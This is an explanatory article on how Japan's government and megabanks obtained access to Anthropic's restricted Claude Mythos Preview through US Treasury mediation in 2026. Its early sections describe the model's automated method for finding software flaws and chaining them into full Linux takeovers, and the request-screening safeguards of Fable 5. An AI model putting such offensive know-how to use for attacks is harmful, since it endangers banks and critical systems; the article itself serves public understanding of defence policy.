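# Japan's access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, arranged with the US Treasury in May 2026

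## What Claude Mythos is and why access to it was restricted

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model that the American company Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic declined to release it to the public, largely because it is so good at finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks. About fifty organisations got access first, nearly all of them American as far as outsiders could tell. Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* reported that on May 12 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, of plans to give Japan's government and Japanese companies access within two weeks. Katayama confirmed on June 2 that Japan had been granted access. Ten days later, a US export-control order on two newer Anthropic models put the arrangement in doubt. Different people have since cited the episode as evidence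 that allies should get such models early, that Washington should guard them more closely, and that no country should rely on a foreign company for them.

### Flaws, attacks and repairs

Suppose a bank runs an app that lets customers send each other money. Before every transfer, the software checks that the amount does not exceed the sender's balance, but the programmer forgot to make it check that the amount is above zero. A customer who asks to send minus 100,000 yen passes the check, because minus 100,000 is less than the account's balance. The software then subtracts a negative number from the sender's balance, which raises it by 100,000 yen, and the recipient's balance falls by the same amount.

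The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break in, steal data or disrupt a system. While the software's maker does not know about the flaw, it is also a zero-day, so no fix exists yet. If a thief writes a script that sends negative transfers to ten thousand customers overnight, that script is an exploit, the code or method that turns a vulnerability into a working attack. Once the maker learns of the flaw, the update it releases to reject sums below zero is a patch.

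Other banks may run the same software, and each has to install the patch itself. The time until they have all done so is called the "patch gap". *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) warns that attackers can use the patch itself to find the flaw. A thief who had never noticed the missing check could compare the old version with the new one, find the mistake, and rob the banks that had not yet installed the patch.

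### What Anthropic announced in April

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. By then it had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code on an isolated machine with no internet connection and giving the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. It repeated this until it either stopped without finding one or produced a bug report with a demonstration attack. To run many copies at once, the researchers first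 had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, then assigned separate copies to different files, starting with the likeliest. A final copy read each report and judged whether the bug was real and important enough to pursue. Human specialists checked the most severe findings before Anthropic reported them to the software's maintainers.

One of those findings resembles the bank's missing check. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had carried a flaw for 27 years that let a stranger crash a machine remotely by connecting to it. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible, but not the start. This omission did no harm on its own. Mythos Preview found a second error nearby, in code that normally could not run. It also found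 that a wildly out-of-range starting number would make the software's arithmetic overflow and trigger the second error.

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that what concerned Anthropic most in its internal tests was Mythos Preview's ability to turn a vulnerability into a small foothold and combine several footholds into a complete attack. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could already find flaws but almost never built a working exploit unaided. A single flaw often gives an intruder very little, perhaps the ability to read a small piece of private memory, but combining it with two or three others can give them control of the machine. Mythos Preview chained several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take full control. Carlini and colleagues report that even Anthropic engineers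 with no formal security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and found a complete, working one the next morning.

### One skill, two uses

A bank's engineers have to find the missing check before they can repair it, and a thief has to do the same work before stealing anything. Writing an exploit also has legitimate uses, because it proves that a flaw is dangerous, and security teams routinely attack their own systems to find weaknesses, a practice known as penetration testing.

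According to Carlini and colleagues, Claude Mythos's hacking ability was an unintended by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them. This makes it hard to block harmful uses without blocking legitimate ones. A filter that blocks every request to probe a payment system for weaknesses also blocks the bank that owns the system, and an attacker's request may be worded identically to an auditor's.

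### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the launch, attributes the decision to restrict access largely to the model's cybersecurity skills. A footnote adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction. The decision was therefore at Anthropic's discretion, and the company could revise it. Anthropic also decided who got access, which is why foreign governments soon came to treat access as negotiable.

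Anthropic restricted access on the guess that giving the model first to those who maintain important software would let them repair the worst flaws before criminals had anything comparable. Carlini and colleagues expect models of this kind to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but they concede that attackers could gain the advantage at first if developers release them carelessly. In June Anthropic estimated that other companies would catch up in six to twelve months. The head start therefore loses value every month, especially for organisations still waiting for access.

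Anthropic intended the restriction to be temporary. It wanted to offer models of this class to all its customers once safeguards could detect and block their most dangerous output, and it planned to test those safeguards first on a less risky model.

Outsiders had to take much of this on trust in April. Maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, and Anthropic could not describe the rest without helping attackers. Instead, it published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld findings so that anyone could later check that it had them at the time. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the secrecy made some of their claims difficult to verify. The three flaws that Anthropic described in its announcement, in OpenBSD, Linux and the video software FFmpeg, already had patches, and they are a firmer basis for judging the model than the totals.

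### Project Glasswing at launch

Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, a programme named after a butterfly with transparent wings. It named eleven partners besides itself: the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, puts the number of initial partners at roughly 50.

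The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. They could scan their own software and the open-source code it depended on, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure the laptops and servers on their networks, and run penetration tests. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) they fed into the model and $125 for every million it produced. They could access it through Anthropic's service or those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Partners agreed to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

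All the core partners had their headquarters in the United States, as Digital Watch noted that month. A day after the launch, the office of Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, described the project in *Senator Coons statement on Anthropic's launch of Project Glasswing* (2026) as a coalition of America's leading technology companies working to fix flaws before the country's adversaries could exploit them.

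It is harder to say how much of the full list was American, since most of the names were missing. Jiji Press reported in May that only some US companies and groups could use the model. The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo* (2026) also counted a handful of European partners, while index.vn had reported in late April that Britain was the only country outside the United States with which Anthropic had shared the model. Japan had no access by any of these accounts. They may differ partly over what counts as access, because Anthropic also lent the model to outside testers, including government organisations, for safety evaluation.

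JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners. By mid-May, however, several US banks had the model and Anthropic was aiming to add British and European ones, according to The Star's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026). Security experts thought banks were especially exposed because so many still run on ageing systems. A Japanese bank in April therefore faced the prospect of attackers with a tool like Mythos Preview, while some of its American competitors were already using Mythos Preview itself to look for their own weaknesses.

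### Which "Mythos"

News reports tend to call every model in the family "Mythos", which has muddled accounts of what Japan received and what it stood to lose. Bessent's promise in May concerned Mythos Preview. On June 9 Anthropic launched two successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems screen requests, and an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those that touch on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Anthropic judged these safeguards sufficient to offer Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had deemed existing safeguards insufficient for a model this powerful. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity block, to those who already had Mythos Preview, as an upgrade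 of similar or somewhat greater strength at less than half the price.

A bank looking for flaws in its own code therefore had limited use for Fable 5, which would pass much of that work to the weaker model. The bank still needed a Mythos model and Anthropic's permission to use it.

The export-control directive of June 12 named Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes Washington cutting off global access to Anthropic's most powerful models. A reader in Tokyo could easily have mistaken the "Mythos model" in the title for the one Katayama had announced two weeks earlier. Anthropic later restored both models and has since updated them twice.

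| Model | Launch in 2026 | Users at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | Glasswing partners, for cybersecurity only |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9 | Existing users of Mythos Preview |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | General public |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | Vetted partners |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | General public |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Vetted organisations, by application |
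| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | General public |

The September release kept the same division, with Fable 5.1 open to all and Mythos 5.1 reserved for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, where security teams apply for one of three tiers of access, and said it would move Glasswing's members into one of them. Organisations that want Mythos for security work now apply through that programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the spring the programme did not yet cover Mythos, so a foreign bank that wanted the model depended on Anthropic to add it to Glasswing's list.

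### The people and institutions in Tokyo

Katayama is both Minister of Finance and Minister of State for Financial Services, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). As finance minister, she is the counterpart of Bessent, who runs the US Treasury. As financial services minister, she is responsible for the Financial Services Agency (FSA), which regulates Japan's banks and other financial firms. She could therefore both ask Washington for the model and press Japanese banks to prepare for it.

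The three largest of those banks, known as the megabanks, are MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank. The Bank of Japan is the central bank. The National Cybersecurity Office coordinates cyber defence across the ministries.

Two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Katayama told reporters that the FSA would meet with the megabanks' parent groups that Friday, April 24, to discuss the model. The Bank of Japan and the Tokyo Stock Exchange would also attend, according to Reuters' *Japan’s financial watchdog to meet top banks to discuss Mythos AI model* (2026). No Japanese company had access to Mythos yet.

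## How the US Treasury arranged the access, April to June 2026

On April 7, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Bessent and Jerome Powell, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's leaders to an urgent meeting at the Treasury's headquarters. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk from the model and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). A week later the Treasury, which would soon promise Japan access to Mythos, was still seeking access itself so that it could look for vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic's Mythos model*.

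Bessent's interest in AI grew out of worry about payments. Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that financial institutions had warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure exposed, including the systems banks use to send each other money. The main one, the Federal Reserve's Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives could not handle all of that traffic. By June Bessent was describing himself as "one of the point people on our AI policy".

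Katayama gave a similar reason for treating Mythos as a matter for finance ministers. She said on June 2 that banks cannot work without cross-border transactions, and that a particularly large volume of instantaneous payments runs between Japan and the United States. Every country also licenses its banks, so governments can speak for them in a way they cannot for most other companies.

### Katayama's alarm in April

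Katayama first discussed Mythos with reporters on April 22. She said that Greece's finance minister, who chairs the group of euro-area finance ministers, had recently raised strong concerns with her about it. After the meeting with the banks on April 24, she called the model "a threat that is already upon us".

She argued, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript, that banks are so closely connected, and deal with each other so quickly, that an attack on one could soon damage markets and public confidence. Almost everyone in Japan has a financial account, and those accounts are linked to public systems. She admitted she did not know what an attack of this kind would look like. The banks already fended off large numbers of attacks every day, but nobody could say where their defences would fail against something far more capable.

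A reporter asked Katayama whether she meant to restrict such models. She doubted that anyone could, since a future system might be as freely available as Linux. She thought models this capable might also be useful for defence, but in the published transcript she said nothing about Japan getting one. The meeting's immediate result was a working group, which she called a Japanese version of Project Glasswing. She also said she expected Bessent to visit after Golden Week, Japan's run of public holidays in late April and early May.

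Japan asked for the model at some point in the next two and a half weeks. Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reported on May 13 that the government had called on the United States to give the banks access, but did not say when it first did so. The government was also negotiating directly with Anthropic, according to VOI's *Japan Seeks Access to Anthropic AI*, which drew on the Japanese news agency Kyodo.

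### Bessent's visit

Bessent stopped in Tokyo on his way to Beijing, where President Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping. On May 10 he posted on X that he would leave on Monday, meet Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, Katayama and others from government and business in Tokyo on Tuesday, and travel to Seoul on Wednesday for talks with China's vice premier. ANI's *Fundamentals of Japanese economy strong and resilient* (2026) quotes the post, in which he said the Tokyo meetings would be about the economic relationship between the US and Japan.

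Katayama and Bessent had dinner on Monday, May 11, for about two hours by her account. The New York Times, which interviewed people with direct knowledge of the meeting, later reported that Bessent had used the dinner to vent his frustration with the Takaichi government's economic policies. He wanted to know why some of the prime minister's advisers were praising a weaker yen and why the Bank of Japan did not have more autonomy, according to Jiji Press' summary of the report, *Bessent Questions Japan's Economic Policy in May*. If the newspaper's sources were right, the dinner left little time to discuss Mythos.

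The promise came the next morning, when the two ministers met from 9:20 to 9:55. The official record from Japan's Ministry of Finance, *Japan-U.S. Finance Ministerial Meeting (May 12, 2026)* (2026), covers the dinner and the meeting together and lists the Middle East, currency markets, cyber threats from AI and supplies of critical minerals as topics. It does not mention Mythos or access. Katayama said that she began the discussion of AI by telling Bessent allies needed to respond together, and that he agreed.

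METI's *Minister Akazawa Holds Meeting with U.S. Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent* (2026) records that by 10:00 Bessent was with the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, for a half-hour meeting on energy and minerals. Bessent also met Takaichi that day. Katayama joined them, along with Atsushi Mimura, her vice minister for international affairs, the head of Japan's National Security Secretariat and the American ambassador. Jiji Press' *PM Takaichi, U.S. Treasury Chief Meet before Trump's China Trip* (2026) reported that Takaichi spoke of the need to reduce the risk of people misusing models such as Mythos. Katayama later said that she had raised the question of access herself, that the prime minister had thanked Bessent, and that Bessent had repeated his intention to provide access as quickly as possible.

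Those two accounts are compatible, since a news agency reporting on the day may have heard only about the risks. Also on May 12, Takaichi told her ministers to put cybersecurity measures in place as soon as possible because of fears of attacks using Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures* (2026).

Bessent also met officials of the three megabanks that Tuesday. At that meeting the American side signalled that it would, in Jiji's words, "positively consider" giving them the model, which is much weaker than what Katayama says Bessent had told her.

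Neither government has said that Japan gave anything in return. Bessent clearly wanted changes in Japanese economic policy that week, but no account of the visit connects them to Mythos.

### How the promise became public

Katayama spoke to reporters at 9:57, two minutes after her meeting with Bessent ended. One asked whether she and Bessent had discussed Mythos. She replied that over the previous two weeks the Treasury had made considerable progress in developing "protocols" with the leading AI developers, naming Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. She said Washington was moving towards sharing with Japan what it had learned from them. She added that China could catch up within six months or a year, so Western partners had to coordinate. The Financial Services Agency's transcript contains no mention of a promise of access.

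That transcript is a provisional translation of an excerpt, with a visible cut in the opening remarks, so it does not prove that she kept silent. She very likely did, because the next day's news reports still relied on anonymous sources for something she would otherwise have told reporters on the record. She may have wanted to wait until Bessent had spoken to the prime minister, though she gave no reason.

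Three reports on May 13 differed on how firm the offer was. The business daily Nikkei reported that the megabanks would get the model as soon as the end of the month, and that Bessent had probably told them so at their meeting. *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (Bridge, 2026) relayed that account for Reuters. A second Reuters report, carried by The Star, cited a person with direct knowledge who expected access in about two weeks. The three banks declined to comment and Anthropic did not respond. Jiji reported only the promise to consider access. Bessent may have been more guarded with the bankers than with Katayama, or Jiji's source may have been more guarded than the others.

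Two days later Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, was in Tokyo to see Masaaki Taira, who leads the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's work on cybersecurity. According to Taira, Sellitto said Anthropic hoped to cooperate fully with Japan's defences and considered Japan one of its most important countries. Taira's account, reported in Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos* (2026), includes no date or commitment on access.

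Katayama came closer to confirming the arrangement on May 18, during the G7 finance ministers' talks in Paris. In remarks published by the Financial Services Agency, she said Japan had already disclosed parts of its discussions with the Treasury. She said it intended to move towards "a certain level of access", including through Project Glasswing, but gave no deadline.

She finally put the promise on the record on Friday, May 22, in answer to questions reporters had submitted earlier. She said Bessent had told her directly at their meeting that the "Government of Japan and the Japanese financial sector" would get access within approximately two weeks. She added that nothing had changed in later exchanges, including those in Paris, and that the government understood that access would follow on that basis. At the end of the Financial Services Agency's transcript, she said she would clarify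 the matter if other ministers or officials had said anything different, but she did not name anyone.

Jiji Press reported the same statement that day as a plan to give access to the Japanese government and "Japanese companies". Jiji's wording would cover a power company or a telephone network, but Katayama's would not. Hers is the better guide to what Bessent promised, because he made the promise to her and Jiji was paraphrasing her. Some of the confusion may have come from Japan's requests, which were wider than the promise. Katayama said on June 2 that she had specifically mentioned other critical industries in the talks and understood them to be included too. But whenever she described Bessent's commitment itself, the only businesses she mentioned were financial, and she described those more narrowly over time.

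| Date | Whose account | Who was to get access | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | Unnamed source, to Reuters | The three megabanks | In about two weeks |
| May 13 | Jiji Press | The three megabanks | None; the US would "positively consider" it |
| May 22 | Katayama | The government and the financial sector | Within about two weeks of May 12 |
| May 22 | Jiji Press, paraphrasing Katayama | The government and Japanese companies | Within two weeks of May 12 |
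| May 29 | Katayama | The government and "trusted" financial institutions | Two weeks "sometimes" becomes four |
| June 2 | Katayama | The government and "some" financial institutions | Granted |

By June 2 Katayama was telling reporters that the promise to "the financial sector" did not mean all financial institutions. The phrase could have covered hundreds of regional banks, insurers and brokers. The English wording is the FSA's provisional translation, so the difference between "trusted" and "some" may not matter much, but the promise had clearly narrowed from the whole sector to selected institutions.

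### Why two weeks became three

The two weeks counted from May 12 ended on Tuesday, May 26. Japan still did not have the model on Friday, May 29, when a reporter asked Katayama about it. She answered that when the Americans say two weeks, it sometimes turns into four. Mimura's office and the FSA were in contact with Washington, and she understood that the matter was going ahead.

She then guessed at the reasons for the delay, saying that the Americans were "probably" considering various matters, such as how to handle an executive order, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript. This seems to be the order that Bessent was helping to shape. Mueller describes it as setting up a voluntary review of advanced models and putting the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for cyber threats. The US government had a reason to hesitate before sending such a model abroad, because it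 was still deciding how to review them at home.

Her other guess concerned Anthropic's relationship with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. As Semafor had reported in April, the department had declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how its technology could be used. Meanwhile, the Treasury was arranging for Japanese banks to use Anthropic's most sensitive product.

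That same afternoon, Katayama had just met OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who told her that certain Japanese financial institutions would get GPT-5.5-Cyber, a rival model, in coordination with the US government. She understood that they already had access and that work would now begin. She noted that OpenAI was not under constraints like those Anthropic faced with the Department of War. The order of events fits her point, since GPT-5.5-Cyber, which nobody had publicly promised for May, arrived before Mythos, which Bessent had promised for that month. But this is weak evidence that the constraints delayed Mythos. The institutions were already OpenAI customers, and OpenAI had an office in Japan, either of which could have made its arrangement quicker.

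On June 2 she described further difficulties, again guessing at what had happened inside the US government. She imagined that, because of the nature of the model, Washington had needed to settle questions about classified information and defence, and to take account of an earlier disclosure about access for the Five Eyes. Japan does not belong to that intelligence partnership, whose members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

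A more ordinary explanation, which Katayama did not offer, is that Japan's access was delayed along with the wider expansion of Glasswing. Japan got the model on the day Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. The company said this expansion followed several weeks of work with its existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. If Japan was always part of that expansion, Bessent's two weeks may have been an estimate of when Anthropic would be ready. Nothing published settles which account is right, and both could be true, since the US government was among those Anthropic was working with.

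### The announcement of June 2

Katayama began briefing reporters at 10:45 p.m. on June 2, 9:45 a.m. in Washington, just after Anthropic announced its expansion. She said the briefing was so late because "we had agreed to coordinate the timing". She then told them that the new participants included Japan's government and some of its financial institutions, as she and the Treasury had agreed some time earlier.

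Exactly three weeks after the meeting with Bessent, Katayama said he had "largely fulfilled" his commitment. She said "about two weeks" often means three or four in practice, so she thought the Americans had acted with great sincerity. The next morning, in a shorter statement that the Financial Services Agency also published, she again thanked Bessent and said the response had come soon enough to show good faith.

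Katayama announced that Japan had permission to use the model, but work with it had not yet started. When reporters asked several times whether Japan had access or was about to get it, she said she understood that access had been granted but had not heard the technical details of when testing would begin. Anthropic was more cautious in its announcement, saying that each new organisation would have to meet its security requirements before gaining access. A bank could therefore have been on the list on June 2 and still have had checks to pass. By June 16, Katayama was saying that testing had started relatively early in Japan compared with other countries, although she also said that Japan was still setting up the environment for it.

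Other Japanese officials confirmed the news the following day. Digital minister Hisashi Matsumoto, who is also responsible for cybersecurity, welcomed the wider access for like-minded nations and said that "the door has opened", according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* took the number of organisations from Anthropic and the news of Japan's inclusion from Katayama.

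### What the Treasury had to give

Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview, so Bessent could not grant Japan access himself. Yet Katayama consistently spoke of a commitment between the two finance ministries, which the US Treasury had honoured.

When reporters pressed her on June 2 to name the banks, she refused, saying the contracts were between private parties. According to the Financial Services Agency's transcript, she said the supplier was a private company "at least in principle", "even if the government is taking a ...". The Japanese government had paid nothing. The governments had decided who should get access, or at least spoke as if they had, but they left the price and other terms to Anthropic and the banks.

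The Treasury's contribution is less clear. Katayama's remarks suggest that it vouched for the recipients. On May 29 she described the underlying American approach as setting a threshold of trustworthiness and allowing access to those who met it. The protocols she had mentioned on May 12 may have been the means of doing this, but she did not say what they contained, and neither the Treasury nor the developers appear to have published them. The Treasury could also assure Anthropic that the administration would not object to a foreign customer. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, so that assurance would have been valuable even if no law required it. Katayama never cited a legal power that would have allowed Bessent to order Anthropic to supply Japan or to forbid it from doing so.

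It is unclear how much difference the Treasury made. Anthropic already wanted to add foreign banks in April, its executive was courting Japanese politicians in May, and the June expansion reached more than a dozen other countries, so Japan might well have been included without Bessent. But Katayama's officials spent three weeks working on the matter with the Treasury, and she blamed the delay on questions that only the US government could answer. She also seems to have known little about Anthropic's plans. When a reporter asked her on May 29 about the company's announcement that it would make comparable technology generally available, she had received no notice of it. She said she would check with the US government and with Anthropic's representatives in Japan, whom she had not yet asked.

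This evidence suggests that the Treasury acted more as a broker than a supplier. It brought Japan's request to Anthropic, which was free to refuse, and probably made it easier for Anthropic to agree. It is not known whether Anthropic would have excluded Japan without the Treasury's involvement.

Bessent's commitment to Katayama did not prevent the Commerce Department from issuing the export-control directive of June 12. On June 16, a reporter reminded Katayama that she had posted on X that the understanding between the two finance ministries was unchanged. She said that interrupting the work would not necessarily be a major problem at that stage, but she also complained, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript, that Washington had not yet given Japan a precise, official explanation. If the Americans were going to control what information they released, she wanted Japan treated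 on a "most-favored basis".

She again turned to Bessent for news of when the service would return. On June 24, she said that "Mythos" was suspended, without specifying which version, but that Bessent had told her it would be back shortly. She did not mention hearing from Anthropic in those remarks, which the Financial Services Agency published.

### The missing American account

Almost everything known about the promise comes from Katayama. Bessent spoke and posted freely during his visit, but he did not mention Mythos in the remarks that news agencies reported. After meeting Katayama, he described "constant and robust" coordination on currencies, according to Daily Sabah's *US Treasury chief touts coordination with Japan on FX moves* (2026). After meeting Takaichi, he listed investment, critical minerals, Trump's trip to Beijing "and other subjects of mutual interest", which could have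 included Mythos. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan (2026) recorded his visit to Takaichi but gave no account of the conversation.

The Treasury often publishes a short summary, or readout, of such meetings. It published one after the two ministers met in Washington in April, titled *Readout from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent's Meeting*, but seems not to have done so for May 12. Anthropic's announcement of June 2 credits collaboration with "the US government" and names neither the Treasury nor Japan. Katayama said that night that her description of access as granted matched the Treasury's wording, so the department had presumably told Tokyo something in writing or in conversation, but it has not made those words public.

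Katayama's account has some outside support. The Reuters source gave the two-week figure nine days before she did, and the model arrived a week late. These facts make it unlikely that she invented or badly misunderstood the promise. They are weaker evidence for details such as the exact list of recipients or what Bessent repeated in front of the prime minister. Katayama also had an interest in crediting the result to her relationship with Bessent, and she did so each time she spoke about it.

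The American silence continued into the winter, although the Treasury issued a readout of the two ministers' virtual meeting in December. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Reaffirms U.S.-Japan Alliance in Call With Finance Minister Katayama* (2026), they discussed supply chains, critical minerals, the yen and the opportunities of "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. The outlet's summary does not mention Mythos.

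## Which Japanese bodies and firms were included

Nobody has published a list of the Japanese organisations that received Mythos Preview. Ministers confirmed that the government and "some" financial institutions received it, but they named no firms. In May, unnamed sources had named the three megabanks, and Katayama's later remarks make it very likely that the sources were right. There is far less evidence about other organisations.

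| Body or firm | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Government of Japan | Confirmed | Katayama on June 2, Matsumoto on June 3 |
| "Some" financial institutions | Confirmed, but without names or a number | Katayama on June 2 and 3 |
| MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, Mizuho Bank | Reported, very likely | Unnamed sources in May, Katayama's hints in June |
| National Cybersecurity Office, as the government's user | Inferred | It leads the government's work on Mythos |
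| Bank of Japan, Tokyo Stock Exchange | Possible, no direct evidence | They attended the April meeting on the threat |
| Power, water and telecommunications operators | Undisclosed | Katayama raised these sectors with Washington |
| Regional and internet banks | Probably left out | No official or news report has counted them in |

### The government

Katayama let Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital and cybersecurity minister, answer most questions about the government's own access. She told reporters on the night of June 2 that she and Matsumoto had agreed on this division of roles.

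Matsumoto spoke the next day, after an extraordinary Cabinet meeting. He said the government had received access to Mythos Preview and would build it into Project YATA-Shield, its package of measures against AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to a Japanese news report quoted in PulseAugur's *Japan's government gains access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI*. Another Japanese report, quoted in PulseAugur's *Japan secures access to AI model Mythos for cyber defense*, said the National Cybersecurity Office had led the preparations since April and had been in contact with Washington and Anthropic. Matsumoto also stressed that Japan's cyber defence would not depend on Mythos alone.

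Neither report says which ministry or office would operate the model. The National Cybersecurity Office is the most likely, since it led the preparations and, as Asia News Network reported, was to work with companies and IT firms on repairing programs. But it could coordinate that work without operating the model itself.

The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, a briefing on the package and on warnings to related organisations, contains an outline of YATA-Shield that also gives other bodies a part. The outline includes technical support from AISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute, and separate measures for the government's own information systems. The FSA may also have a role. On June 16 Katayama said that "we" were setting up a testing environment, which could have meant her agency, the banks or the government as a whole.

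Glasswing's launch terms let partners scan their own software and the open-source code it depended on. If Japan joined on those terms, which systems could be scanned would depend on who had access. A ministry could look for flaws in its own systems, but would not automatically be allowed to use the model on a power company's systems.

### The three megabanks

On June 2, Katayama refused to name the financial institutions, citing private contracts. Reporters asked whether they were the companies already in the news, whether they included the megabanks and how many there were. She declined to answer each time, but said that reporters could probably "infer" the answer and that she expected the facts to come out before long.

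Asked about the megabanks, she mentioned the scale of their transactions and the industry's rotating leadership role, probably meaning the chairmanship of the Japanese Bankers Association, which the largest banks take in turn. The next morning, according to the Financial Services Agency, she spoke of institutions "aiming to be among the world's leading institutions", a description that fits the megabanks much better than a regional lender.

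On June 2 she said that when she first spoke about the matter at a press conference, "the participants in Glasswing were mainly the three megabanks". She almost certainly meant the working group on AI threats, which she called "Japan's version of Glasswing" in the same briefing, published by the Financial Services Agency, or the April meeting that led to it. She had first spoken about the matter in April, when no Japanese company had the model, so her remark is not an outright confirmation.

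Her remarks on June 24 are better evidence. She said that the three megabanks could now have a security tool from Google, that OpenAI's offering was already available and that the Mythos service would probably resume soon. "We can now compare the offerings from all three companies," she added, according to the Financial Services Agency. These remarks suggest that the megabanks had used Mythos, since she seems to have been talking about the same banks throughout and a service can only resume for those who had it before, but she did not say so outright.

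Her naming of the banks that day also casts some doubt on her earlier reason for silence, since Google's arrangement was with private companies too. She may have named them because everyone involved was ready to go public. The security chief of one large bank attended the meeting with Google's parent company, Alphabet, where the arrangement was accepted. Anthropic, by contrast, did not name any of the organisations it added to Glasswing in June.

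The press reports that named the megabanks all date from May, before Japan had access. FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic’s restricted AI cybersecurity model* says the banks were "set to gain access within weeks", although its headline suggests they already had it. It relies on the same Nikkei and Reuters reporting as the other accounts, so it is not separate confirmation. Global Finance's *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense*, from the July/August issue, says that "major financial institutions" had obtained Mythos, but it names the three banks only in connection with AI tools in general, including Google's.

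According to Bridge, Nikkei's report was about the three groups' banking arms. Each group also owns other financial businesses, such as a securities firm, but no report said those would get the model. Neither the banks nor Anthropic's Japanese unit appears to have identified any recipients.

### Other financial institutions

"Some" financial institutions could mean more than three. Jiji Press wrote "several" when it reported Katayama's announcement, which does not narrow the number much.

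The Bank of Japan and the Tokyo Stock Exchange are plausible candidates for access because so many other institutions depend on their systems. The Financial Services Agency recorded that the central bank's governor, Kazuo Ueda, attended the April 24 meeting with the exchange's representative, a Mr. Yamaji, and its executive responsible for cybersecurity. But the meeting was about defending against the threat, so their attendance is not evidence that they later received the model.

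Katayama did not say which financial institutions the arrangement excluded. No report has identified a regional bank, internet bank, insurer or independent broker as a recipient, so most of these firms were probably excluded, although one or two could be among the recipients she would not name.

Banks without Mythos still had to prepare for attackers who might have a similar tool. On May 22 the FSA and the Bank of Japan issued a joint emergency directive. Global Finance reported that the FSA was urging banks to deal with the greatest risks first and move towards "zero-trust" security, in which a system keeps checking users' identities instead of trusting anyone already inside the network.

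Katayama expected the excluded institutions to benefit indirectly. On May 29 she told reporters that major financial institutions' IT vendors also served other large clients, and could apply what they learned to any systems their clients had in common. The government would also share the knowledge with its working group, according to the Financial Services Agency.

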